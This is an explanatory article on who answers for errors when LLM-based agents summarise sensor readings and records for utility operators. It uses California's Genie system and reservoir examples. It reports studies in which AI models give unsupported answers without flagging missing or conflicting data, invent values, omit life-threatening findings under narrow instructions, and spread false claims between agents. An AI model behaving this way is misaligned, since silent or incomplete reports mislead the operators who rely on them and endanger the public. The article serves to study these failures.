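# Who is accountable when an AI agent gives infrastructure operators wrong or incomplete readings

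## What an aggregating agent does between the sensor and the operator

Electricity, gas and water utilities run their networks from control rooms. Operators rarely see the pipes, lines and pumps, which are spread across a city or several states. They work from measurements sent over telemetry links and from databases of past measurements, maintenance records and operating procedures. For decades, software has displayed those measurements and sounded an alarm when one crossed a limit. Some utilities are now adding software that fetches readings and records from several sources and summarizes them for staff. This software, called an aggregating agent, is built on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The summary it gives staff is called its report.

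An agent's report can contain a wrong number or leave out one that mattered. If a control-room operator (the person on shift who monitors the system and responds to it) then makes a bad decision, several parties have contributed to it. The utility chose the agent, one or more suppliers built it, the operator relied on it, and the faulty reading may have come from another company's sensor. Who should be held accountable depends partly on the law and partly on the engineering, which determines what each party could have seen and changed.

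### From the sensor to the screen

At a pumping station, for example, a sensor converts the pressure in a water main into an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the sensor's range is 0 to 10 bar, 4 milliamps means 0 bar, 12 means 5 and 20 means 10. A small computer at the station, called the remote terminal unit, measures the current, converts it to bar and usually adds the time. The scale starts at 4 milliamps so that the unit can distinguish an empty pipe from a broken wire, which carries no current.

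The remote terminal unit passes that distinction on in a quality flag, which marks each reading as good, doubtful or bad. DNP3, a communication protocol common among North American utilities, has separate flags for a lost connection, a value beyond the sensor's range and a value that someone has overridden. OPC UA, a standard for moving industrial data between programs, grades each value as good, uncertain or bad. The number and its flag are separate items of data, so a program further along can read the number and ignore the flag.

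The reading travels from the station by radio, fibre or mobile network to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers measurements for the whole network and sends commands back. SCADA either polls each station every few seconds or waits for the station to send a value that has changed by more than a set amount. It checks the value against alarm limits and displays it on the control-room screen. When the link fails, SCADA normally keeps the last value and marks it as old. If the mark is lost, the operator sees a stale value, which is an old reading shown as if it were current.

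SCADA also copies the reading to a historian, a database for time-stamped measurements. Many historians save space by discarding points that lie close to a straight line between their neighbours, then fill the gaps by interpolation when someone requests the data. Utilities often copy the historian to a server on the business network so that office software never connects to the control equipment. The agent usually works on this network. In December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, say that language models typically run on business networks, possibly using exported data.

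By the time a pressure reading reaches the agent, it has passed through a sensor, a remote terminal unit, a telemetry link, SCADA and perhaps two databases, each with its own clock and its own way of treating missing data. The control-room operator may still have the original SCADA value on a neighbouring screen and can compare it with the agent's version if there is a reason to check.

### What the agent adds

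An engineer decides in advance where each reading appears on a dashboard, and alarms have fixed thresholds. When a reading fails to arrive, its box goes blank or changes colour, and people learn where to look. An agent instead writes a new report each time, choosing which sources to query, what to calculate from the results, what to mention and how to word it.

Suppose a supervisor asks an agent whether pressure in the eastern district is normal. The agent has to work out which stations belong to the district and what period to check. It queries 40 stations, receives readings from 37, averages them and writes that pressure is normal, at 4.8 bar. The report's coverage, the share of expected readings that were present, is 92.5%. A dashboard would show three blank boxes, but the agent's sentence doesn't show that any readings are missing. To check the figure, the supervisor would need its provenance,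 which is the record of the sources, times and calculation behind it. The emphasis can also change when the same question is asked again about the same data, because language models usually have some randomness built in.

The best-documented real example is Genie, which the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI) built for the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). CAISO runs the high-voltage grid for most of California but doesn't own the lines. Genie helps CAISO staff review outage requests, the notices that companies send when they want to take a line or generator out of service. CAISO technology managers Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan give a sample question in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*: which maintenance requests could limit Path 66 tomorrow? Genie is meant to cite particular past requests, operating procedures and public price data in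 its answer.

Path 66, the group of lines between California and Oregon, is also known as the California-Oregon Intertie, or COI. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro, an OATI executive, uses this name to show what can go wrong before any data has moved. A general-purpose chatbot asked which outages affect "COI" might take the letters to mean a certificate of insurance. That mistake is easy to spot, but if an agent used last year's boundary to answer a question about water pressure in "the eastern district", the error would be much harder to catch because the answer would still be about water pressure.

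Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* describes how Genie divides the work among several agents. One scans each request, including its free-text notes, for terms from CAISO's own dictionary and flags possible discrepancies. Others search past outages for similar equipment, locations and procedures. Report-writing agents then combine these results into nightly summaries for the transmission, generation and reliability departments. OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur told the outlet that Genie could narrow hundreds of procedure documents down to the three that matter for a batch of outages, and then to the relevant paragraphs. "We're not really doing predictions here," he said. Even without making predictions, Genie determines which documents staff will probably not read when it selects those three.

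Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, separates AI that automates paperwork from AI that supports decisions, and Khuhro relays his view that confusing the two often leads to disappointment. An aggregating agent is hard to place in either category because its output looks like paperwork but people use it to make decisions. The finished look of the text is itself a hazard. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews language models as research assistants for power engineers, cautions that a report can look complete without its conclusions being reliable, and that unreasonable assumptions in intermediate steps can stay hidden if a system checks only whether the task was finished. The paper covers research rather than control rooms, but a control-room operator has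 less time than a researcher to recheck the steps.

### How an agent that cannot touch anything can still do harm

Many utilities will give an agent read-only access, so it can query databases but cannot open a valve or trip a breaker. CAISO's managers likewise planned for Genie to advise staff, who would make the final decision. These limits keep an agent from causing harm by operating equipment itself, but it can still cause harm if staff act on a wrong or incomplete report.

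If a local power failure stopped both the pumps and the radios at the three silent pumping stations, pressure there is close to zero and the true district average is about 4.4 bar, not 4.8. Even an average of 4.4 would hide the fact that some streets have no water. The supervisor reads "normal" and sends nobody. The agent changed nothing in the network, but the repair crew leaves hours late, and in the meantime low pressure may let contaminated groundwater into the pipes.

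An operator makes an omission error by failing to act because an automated report left something out, and a commission error by acting on an automated report that is wrong. For example, an operator commits the second kind when the agent gives yesterday's tank level as today's and the operator starts a pump that overfills the tank. Psychologists trace both errors to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reader might notice that a wrong tank level looks odd but has no reading to question when a station is missing from the report.

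At a 2026 conference panel that OATI convened, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, argued that agents working in real time need guaranteed fresh data, because stale data leads to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures. For CAISO, California's main grid operator, the equivalent of a bad reading is a bad outage record. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare checking requests to airport security, where a single error can have serious consequences, and note that inaccurate or incomplete data can cause problems in real-time operation.

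An audience member asked the panel how to test for cases where a model misses a critical event. By Khuhro's account, the panellists recommended comparing AI output with classical methods, validating each use separately, and keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve an action before it is taken. Khuhro calls this person a second line of defence, but that holds only if the person has some other way of learning about the event. A reviewer who knows about the night's outages only from the agent's summary can't tell whether the summary left one out.

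### The parties, and what it means to answer for a report

Outside companies, including transmission owners, generation companies and local utilities, submit outage requests to CAISO, and companies like these own much of the measuring equipment on a grid. A sensor owner controls calibration, maintenance and the accuracy of the data it sends. The utility, meaning whoever runs the infrastructure (including CAISO), decides whether to use an agent, which data to connect to it and what staff may do with its reports. The control-room operator or a control-room analyst decides what to do on the day.

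On the supply side, the integrator connects a language model to the utility's data and writes the queries, checks and screens around it. The model developer trains the underlying model, often without knowing where it will be used. One firm can hold several of these roles. OATI, for example, built Genie, runs it in its own data centres and already supplied CAISO with other software, including the outage management system that Genie works in. The regulator oversees all of these parties and can demand explanations and impose penalties. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, reported regulators' view that the increasing use of AI to manage public utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

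People arguing about these parties mix up responsibility, accountability and liability. Responsibility is the duty to do a task or see that it gets done, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. Each can fall to a different party. After the missed water outage, the night supervisor may have been responsible for checking the report, the utility may be accountable to its regulator, and a court or a contract may settle whether the integrator is liable for any of the cost.

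Documents about AI in power systems often leave unclear exactly who is accountable. Meng and colleagues write that responsibility "remains with researchers and institutions", which rules out the software but doesn't settle how the people and their employer should divide it. Responsibility is also unclear inside companies. At a 2024 workshop on AI in critical infrastructure held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives pass to one another. The workshop's report recommended that companies name who is responsible for that risk.

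### How far utilities had got by late 2026

Genie is the clearest case of an aggregating agent in daily use. OATI began with several months of listening sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff. In July 2025 CAISO was still testing four agents one at a time and aimed to have them in its outage software by December. CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), still called the project a pilot at the end of that year in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. At the 2026 panel, Gopakumar Gopinathan of CAISO presented it as in production.

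The details of that presentation come from Khuhro, whose company sells the product. CAISO also oversees grid reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role it receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours. Each night, before the reviewers start work, Genie checks the next day's 500-plus requests against models, market effects and past cases in under eight minutes. Another agent monitors critical outages continuously and raises alerts as conditions change.

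Forty hours over some 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each, while Genie spends less than a second. Repeating every check would erase the time saving, so the gain depends on reviewers accepting most of what the report contains. Khuhro reports minutes saved and a new display of spare generating capacity, but gives no figure for how often Genie misses a problem or raises a false one. Thakur told Latitude Media in 2025 that review time was the first measure the project would focus on. Khuhro describes the setting as a live control room, but the nightly reports are closer to desk work for the next day and deal mainly with written requests, not raw sensor readings.

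Other large grid organisations are at earlier stages or using AI for something else. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, has deployed HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project that reviews applications to connect new power plants. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) lists what AI tools could do for PJM's operations, including outage planning and assessing the health of transformers, and rules out autonomous operation of the grid. MISO, PJM's counterpart in the Midwest, announced a collaboration with Microsoft on 6 January 2026, according to Global Transmission's *MISO and Microsoft collaborate on unified data platform*. The American Public Power Association reported that the collaboration's aims include AI-driven help in detecting and diagnosing grid conditions, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant for control-room staff,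 but these are plans and don't show that an agent is already in use.

Much of what utilities call AI does forecasting or optimisation and produces no written report. In *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, Larson (2026) reported savings at two American power companies of $20 million from better dispatch of power plants and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, Wilden (October 2026) named maintenance planning and demand forecasting among the applications, and found that uneven or unauditable output was holding back wider use.

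The research prototypes come closer to an agent that reads the state of the grid and explains it. eGridGPT, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), combines language models with a simulated copy of the grid. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists floods of 1,000 alarms an hour and too many separate displays among the reasons for building it. Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind lets a control-room operator put questions to several grid-analysis tools through one system. Argonne reports that GridMind consistently produced correct results in tests with different AI models. Researchers have also built a prototype for the Greek transmission grid.

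The US government wants to move such work into control rooms through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy (DOE) programme that links its 17 national laboratories to speed up research with AI. DOE aims to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster in planning, connection of new plants, operations and security. The part of the programme closest to an aggregating agent is a proposed national AI platform for energy system operators, which PNNL (2026) described in February. NLR leads the project, with Argonne and Oak Ridge as co-leaders and six more laboratories in support. The laboratories plan to train the model on grid control data, records of past emergencies and stress tests, then have grid staff test whether it helps them. Marcelo Elizondo, a PNNL technical lead, said that staff reviewing market data can have as little as three hours to make important decisions.

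Other Genesis money goes to projects further from the control room. NLR's *Genesis Mission* lists a University of Alaska Fairbanks project on real-time AI for Alaskan utilities among the programme's first round of proposal awards, made in July 2026. Brookhaven Lab leads a three-year, $14.2 million project whose partners include Con Edison, National Grid and New York's grid organisation. The project aims to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, mainly to plan for new demand. POWER Magazine reported that the Department of Energy is also developing agents to help developers correct their applications to connect power plants, and that grid organisations estimate 80% to 90% of these applications are deficient. Errors in these applications can wait for a second person to check them, unlike an error in a pressure reading during a night shift.

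## How a wrong or missing reading gets into the report

Suppose a water company stores treated water in twelve reservoirs, each with a level sensor and a radio link to the control room. One night, nine of them are 80% full. The other three have drained to 20%, and their links have failed. The true average is 65%. A supervisor asks an aggregating agent for the average, and the agent finds only nine of the twelve readings, or 75% coverage. Depending on how it treats the three gaps, it can report 80%, 60% or something in between without making an arithmetic error.

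A reading can also go wrong before the agent receives any data or after it finishes calculating. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) traces infrastructure AI's errors of omission and commission to a system's inputs, processing or output. Different companies often look after these parts, so where a fault starts affects who could have prevented it.

### Faults in the sensor and the link

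The remote terminal unit can flag a broken wire, but a drifting sensor is harder to catch. Dirt or ageing shifts the sensor's output a little each month, but the current stays between 4 and 20 milliamps, so the unit still flags the reading as good. If one of the nine working sensors shows 90% for a reservoir that is 80% full, the average of the nine rises by only 1.1 points. Nobody will find the fault from the average, but an engineer might find it by comparing that reservoir's level with the flow in and out.

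CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that good, consistently formatted sensor data is hard to collect from scattered sites. They are mainly concerned with data for training models, but an agent that reads live values depends on the same sensors.

A lost link can leave a gap or a stale value. Suppose the agent queries the historian for the latest level at each reservoir, and the three with lost links each show 80%, recorded six hours ago before they began to drain. The average is then 80%, and coverage appears to be 100%. If the links failed halfway through the draining, with the three at 50%, the average is 72.5%. Counting the readings won't reveal either error, because all twelve are present. The agent would have to check the age of each reading.

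When the links come back, the historian may interpolate between the last reading before the break and the first one after it. The record will then show a smooth decline that no sensor measured. A report on that night written a week later may therefore differ from the one staff read at the time.

### Wrong tag, unit or time window

Each measured point in a control system has a tag, a short name such as RES07_LEVEL. Large utilities have thousands of tags, and different contractors may have named them over several decades. RES07_LEVEL could be the measured level and RES07_LEVEL_SP the setpoint, the level the pumps are set to maintain. The control centre stores the setpoints itself, so they remain available when a radio link fails. An agent that mistook 80% setpoints for measured levels at the three reservoirs that had stopped reporting would report 80% again, this time with full coverage and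 no old readings.

A model can choose between two spreadsheet columns without good reason. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions with known answers, altered the data files behind them and tested eight language models on the results. In one file of staff evaluations, they gave two different columns the same header, "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared the columns and found 399 rows where they differed. It used the first column because the software that loaded the file had added a suffix to the name of the second. It reported that 58.48% of staff were high performers, without warning that the other column gave 69.79%.

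Mixed units cause errors that are harder to notice. If the reservoirs are 5 metres deep, 80% full is 4 metres. Suppose one of the nine working stations sends its level in metres and the others send percentages. An agent that reads 4.0 as 4% gets an average of 71.6% instead of 80%, and no one would find that figure strange.

An agent can also retrieve readings from the wrong time window. Many databases store times in UTC, which is eight hours ahead of California in winter. An agent that asks for readings from midnight to 6 a.m. without converting the times will get readings from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m. the day before, when the three reservoirs may still have been full. Shi and colleagues produced a similar confusion by merging ten monthly staff lists into one and removing the months. When they asked for monthly results, GPT-5.5 grouped people by the month they were hired. It mentioned the substitution,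 but its table ran from 2017 to 2025 and did not show the monthly results they had asked for.

Some of the alterations left the correct answer available and changed only how the file presented it. Shi and colleagues counted how often these changes made a model give a wrong answer to a question it had previously got right. The average across two sets of questions was 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 (the steadiest model), 13.2% for GPT-5.5 and 37% for the weakest model. The most damaging change for all eight models was adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations. A utility's data contains many such rows, including readings flagged as bad and values recorded while a technician tests a sensor. A quality flag can therefore reach the agent intact and still have no effect on the answer.

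### What the average does with the gaps

Even if every label is right, the agent still has to choose how to handle the three missing reservoirs. The table shows how the report might read under each of five choices on a night when true average storage is 65%.

| Treatment of the three silent reservoirs | Figure | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | "Average storage is 80%." |
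| Count them as zero | 60% | "Average storage has fallen to 60%." |
| Use their last values, from when they were 80% full | 80% | "Average storage across all twelve reservoirs is 80%." |
| Leave them out and give the coverage | 80% of nine | "Nine of twelve reservoirs average 80%. Three are not reporting." |
| Give the range the gaps allow | 60% to 85% | "Average storage is between 60% and 85%. Three reservoirs are not reporting." |

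The range comes from assuming first that the reservoirs without readings are all empty, then that they are all full. It is wide, but it is the only figure in the table that the available readings support for all twelve reservoirs. Counting the missing readings as zero is off by 5 points and leaving them out is off by 15, but zero is closer only by luck. If those reservoirs had been 80% full, counting them as zero would have shown a 20-point fall, and operators might have sent crews out unnecessarily.

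The right formula also depends on whether the question is about the average level or the total water stored. If each of the three reservoirs with missing readings has twice the capacity of each of the others, the average level is still 65%, but the company's reservoirs are 56% full overall.

*Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025), a survey of agents that analyse data, describes filling gaps and removing incomplete rows as a routine part of data cleaning. This does little harm when the gaps are unrelated to the missing values. In a utility they are often related, because a power cut that stops a station from reporting can also stop its pumps, so the reservoirs missing from the data are more likely to be low. Sharma and Pursiainen note that electricity and communications often act as hubs from which failures spread to other infrastructure.

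Shi and colleagues also measured how models respond when the data can't support an answer. In about 1,200 of their tasks, they removed something essential or added a contradiction, so that the right response was to decline or ask for clarification. GPT-5.5 did best, but it failed to give a valid refusal, even a partial one, in 67% of tasks from one set of questions and 70% from the other. The other seven models failed in 80% to 96% of tasks.

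Two of the published cases closely match the reservoir errors. In one, the question asked how many people appeared in both of two lists, but the researchers had removed one list. Qwen3.6-27B found that the file was missing and still answered "0". In the other, one of 21 suppliers had no transaction amount. Gemini 3 Pro averaged the remaining 20 and presented the result as the average for all 21. Both models had come across the gap while working, but neither mentioned it in its answer. Of the failures the researchers classified, 74.8% were silent, meaning the model gave an unsupported answer with no sign of a problem.

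The models handled conflicting information worse than missing information. On a scale where a full refusal scores 100% and a partial one 50%, the eight models averaged 16.5% when information was missing and 0.5% when it conflicted. One file held two sets of carbon dioxide readings for the same second, 1,520 and 900 in the first column. GLM-5.2 detected the duplicate, checked only that every value was a number, and calculated emission rates from both sets. An agent could face the same problem at a reservoir where the main and backup sensors disagree.

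The researchers used spreadsheet questions and deliberately damaged the data, so the failure rates don't predict how often a utility's agent will be wrong. Warning the models about damaged data improved their scores, but the scores stayed low. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a capable model will mention a gap without being asked.

### What the text invents or leaves out

The model then turns the results into sentences and may add something that was not in the data. It could write that reservoir 11 is at 78%, a figure that looks right beside eight or nine others near 80%. The prototype for the Greek grid invented values for missing data in this way. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that such fabrications can give staff false information for their decisions. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

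An AI agent can leave something out of a report without making anything up. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether a narrow request makes a model omit a danger that it would otherwise report. The paper compares this to inattentional blindness in people. In a well-known experiment, people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

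Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios by pairing each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight dangerous findings elsewhere in the same scan, such as air trapped in the chest and pressing on the heart. Each model received every scenario under each of three instructions. The focused instruction was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, the strict one was to report only the nodule, and the open one was to report all clinically significant findings.

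The measure compares each model's answers to the same scenario under an open instruction and a focused one. If the model reports the trapped air under the open instruction (scored 1) but omits it under the focused one (scored 0), the gap for that scenario is 1. Shin leaves out any scenario where the model misses the danger under the open instruction, since that would show a lack of ability rather than an effect of the request. Two language models judged the answers and agreed closely.

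The models reported the danger almost every time under the open instruction. Under the focused one, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Under the strict instruction, none of the four reported it in any scenario. The strict result is less troubling because the models were following the instruction, whereas the focused request for a detailed work-up of a nodule doesn't forbid mentioning a life-threatening finding beside it. The models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases overall, so a check on whether the task was finished would have passed most of these reports.

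Shin then gave 24 of the scenarios to three larger models. Under the narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger in 83% to 96% of scenarios, including 96% even when the instruction said that any mention of other findings would count as failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in 0% to 9%. GPT-5 never reported it, but it returned so many empty answers that only nine scenarios were usable for the focused instruction and 21 for the strict one. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, so extra reasoning alone evidently doesn't fix the problem. Shin suggests that developers may weigh following instructions and reporting hazards differently in training. Outsiders can't confirm this without the developers' records.

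Short answers made the omissions worse. When Shin asked a single narrow question, the answers averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open request, and almost none mentioned the danger. When Shin asked three questions and the answers were longer, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 88% of scenarios, while the OpenAI models still never did. A utility that asks for a two-line summary may therefore get one that leaves out the danger.

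The structure of Shin's test carries over to utilities, where someone may also ask a narrow question about data that contains something more urgent. A supervisor who asks for average storage may get a correct average and no mention of a low-chlorine alarm at one of the reservoirs. The percentages don't carry over. Shin's scenarios stated the danger in words, whereas a utility's warning may be a flag in a table or a missing row, which could be harder to pick up even with an open request. How alarming the content is also seems to matter, since 36 driving scenarios with more conspicuous hazards produced fewer omissions. Several of the models are also old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024 and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and Opus 4.8's results show that the behaviour varies a great deal between models.

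Shin also tested whether a second model could catch what the first left out. GPT-4o mini wrote focused reports on 24 scenarios and mentioned the hidden danger in none of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description of the scan and an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It found all 24. On another 24 scenarios with no hidden danger, it raised three false alerts (12%), but it did not invent an acute condition in any of them.

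The reviewer could find the omissions because it had the original data as well as the report. But at a 12% false-alert rate, a reviewer that checked the 500 or more outage requests CAISO handles each night would raise about 60 false alerts, and staff might soon stop reading alerts carefully.

### When a second agent repeats the error

Some systems divide the work among agents. In CAISO's Genie, several agents search and check records and others write the summaries. In a water company, one agent might calculate that storage is at 80% from the nine reservoirs that reported, then pass the figure to a second agent, which puts it in the nightly report. The next morning, a third agent might read that report and write that storage is steady at 80%. The figure would then be in two documents, neither of which mentions the missing data.

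According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a wrong or missing reading gets into the report when agents treat each other's output as a premise, repetition makes claims seem better supported, and the system stores unverified claims and reuses them. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) adds that agreement between agents can then be mistaken for evidence that a claim is correct.

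Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how a false statement spreads in six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. They planted one, an out-of-date notice about moving a data source, in the first agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks every agent did, including in groups where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

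Their model gives each agent that already accepts the statement a fixed chance, β, of passing it to another agent in each round. If *k* agents accept it, the chance that a listener accepts it in that round is 1 − (1 − β)^k. The researchers estimated β at 0.37 for groups in which every agent talks to every other. In these groups, one believer has a 37% chance per round of convincing a listener, and three together have a 75% chance, even though the second and third add no new evidence.

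In two frameworks with a supervising agent at the centre, an error that began with the supervisor reached the whole group, while one that began with an outlying agent reached only 10% to 16% of it. Later corrections also took more effort, because the contaminated work had grown from one round at the second step to nearly four at the sixth.

When Xie and colleagues put a plain false claim in an ordinary message instead of the standing instructions, it rarely affected the final result. For a utility, this suggests that an outdated list of reservoirs in an agent's instructions may be more dangerous than a false claim in a message from another agent. A wrong reading may differ from both, because an agent that writes the report without seeing the original levels has no grounds for rejecting a reading of 80%.

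A central check reduces the spread of errors but doesn't stop it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements of agents. Errors in the agents' working steps grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and their output was combined unchecked, and by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinating agent checked the work. But error growth did not significantly predict how well a system performed overall, so these figures are a poor guide to the number of wrong reports.

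Using more agents can still be worthwhile. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a centrally coordinated group scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis that could be split into separate parts, while separate agents did 70% worse on planning where each step depended on the last. Collecting levels from twelve reservoirs is easy to split up, but deciding what the three missing readings mean for tomorrow's supply requires considering all the results together.

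### How small error rates add up

A report can fail at any stage, so high reliability at each one still leaves a noticeable error rate overall. Take five stages: the sensor, the link, the choice of data, the calculation and the text. If stage *i* has an error probability of p_i, and the stages fail independently, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

If each of the five stages is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A utility that produces one report a day would get about 18 reports a year with an error, though many of the errors would be too small to matter. If each stage is right 95% of the time, the chance rises to 22.6%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a similar limit for a group of agents, also assuming independent errors. Without checks, the group's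 chance of failure is at most the number of agents times the chance for one.

Nobody has measured these five rates for an aggregating agent in a working utility, and 99% is only an illustration. Consistency tests give some idea of what to expect from the stages that depend on a language model. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

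One of their measures is (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed when an agent repeats the same task. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every time scores 1, because the formula measures repeatability, not correctness. A utility could at least find a fault that occurs every time during testing, but one that occurs in a fifth of runs may not show up until the agent is in use.

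Rabanser and colleagues also propose measuring how much accuracy an agent keeps when a data source times out, or when a database changes its date format or field order. Utilities routinely see radio links drop and software upgrades rename columns, and an agent that worked the day before may then start to misread the data.

More recent models usually answer easy questions correctly, but still not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be correct on every repeated try and every variant.

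Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so ordinary work should produce fewer errors. They also tested single answers, without tools or multiple steps. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. An agent that reads levels from a database avoids most of these errors, but one that works from screenshots of control-room displays or photographs of gauges does not.

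The weakest part of the chain formula is its assumption that the five stages fail independently. If they always failed together, only 1% of reports would contain an error, and if they never failed together, 5% would. Dependence therefore can't push the total much above the formula's 4.9%, but it can concentrate the errors on the worst nights. Suppose each stage is 99.9% reliable on nine nights out of ten and 90.9% reliable on the tenth, when there is a storm and operators most need to know how much water they have. Each stage still averages 99%, and the share of reports with an error falls to about 4.2% overall, but on stormy nights it is 38%.

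A second reviewer also helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their misses are independent. If they share the same blind spots, both can miss as many as one in ten, in which case the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least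 one of the 15 had the correct answer for 98.4% of the questions.

Asking several models for average storage may therefore produce several reports of 80%. Shin's reviewer did better because, unlike the first model, it had the job of looking for what the report had left out. For the reservoirs, that would mean giving the second model the report and the list of all twelve stations, and asking which stations had sent no current reading.

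## The view that the utility answers for what its staff are told

A water company that uses an agent to report on its reservoirs knows how many it has, which radio links tend to fail, who reads the nightly report and what they use it for. The firm that trained the language model knows none of this, and the integrator knows only what the company has told it. If the report gives storage as 80% while three of the company's twelve reservoirs are nearly empty, the company was in the best position to prevent the mistake and, on this view, should answer for it. Most infrastructure regulators start from the same principle, though few have yet had to apply it to a language model.

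### Why the duty stays with the utility

A utility usually holds a licence or franchise to supply its area, often without competitors, in exchange for duties to the public. People can't switch to another water company when theirs performs badly, so they depend on a regulator to enforce those duties. The regulator can question the licence holder, fine it and in extreme cases take the licence away. It usually has no such power over a software firm, which may be in another country. If a utility could avoid responsibility for bad reports by blaming its software supplier, the regulator would often be unable to hold anyone accountable.

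The utility also controls how staff use the agent. It decides which databases to connect, whether staff keep their old screens and how many people are on shift to check the agent's readings. In the earlier example, where three of 40 pressure stations had stopped reporting, a manager could have required every report to state how many stations it covered, or kept a dashboard on the next screen that would have shown the three stations as blank boxes. Either step would have exposed the gap without requiring access to the model.

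A utility still answers for what its staff are told when it hires a contractor. Lawyers call a duty non-delegable when a company can pay someone else to do the work but remains responsible if it is done badly. Under the US quality rules for nuclear plants, for example, a licence applicant may give quality-assurance work to contractors but "shall retain responsibility" for the programme. The supplier may still be liable, because the utility can try to recover its losses under the contract and people who are harmed may have a product liability claim. But the regulator can ask the utility what went wrong without waiting for those disputes to end.

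### What the power grid's rules require

On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working, and the control-room staff didn't know for more than an hour. Several power lines failed in that time, and the blackout that followed cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Although the bug was in a supplier's software, a task force set up by the two governments listed FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its own system among the main causes, partly because the company had no procedure for making sure staff knew whether their monitoring tools were working.

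Grid companies in the United States have since had to follow standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. The standard most relevant to an agent that aggregates readings is TOP-010-1(i), on real-time monitoring. It covers companies that operate transmission lines and the organisations that keep supply and demand in balance. In a 2016 order, FERC described the standard's aims as warning control-room operators when alarms fail, showing them how good their information is, and correcting deficient information. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1* put a similar duty on reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across large regions. CAISO, which uses Genie, is a reliability coordinator.

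According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), a company's written procedure must include criteria for judging real-time data. These may cover values outside a set range, values that have not changved within a set time, manually entered values and anything else marked as suspect. The procedure must also show staff the quality of the data, for example through colours or quality flags. When bad data affects the company's assessment of the grid, the company must raise the problem with whoever supplied the data. It can notify the sensor's owner, switch to another source or enter a value manually. The company therefore shares responsibility for dealing with a faulty sensor that someone else owns.

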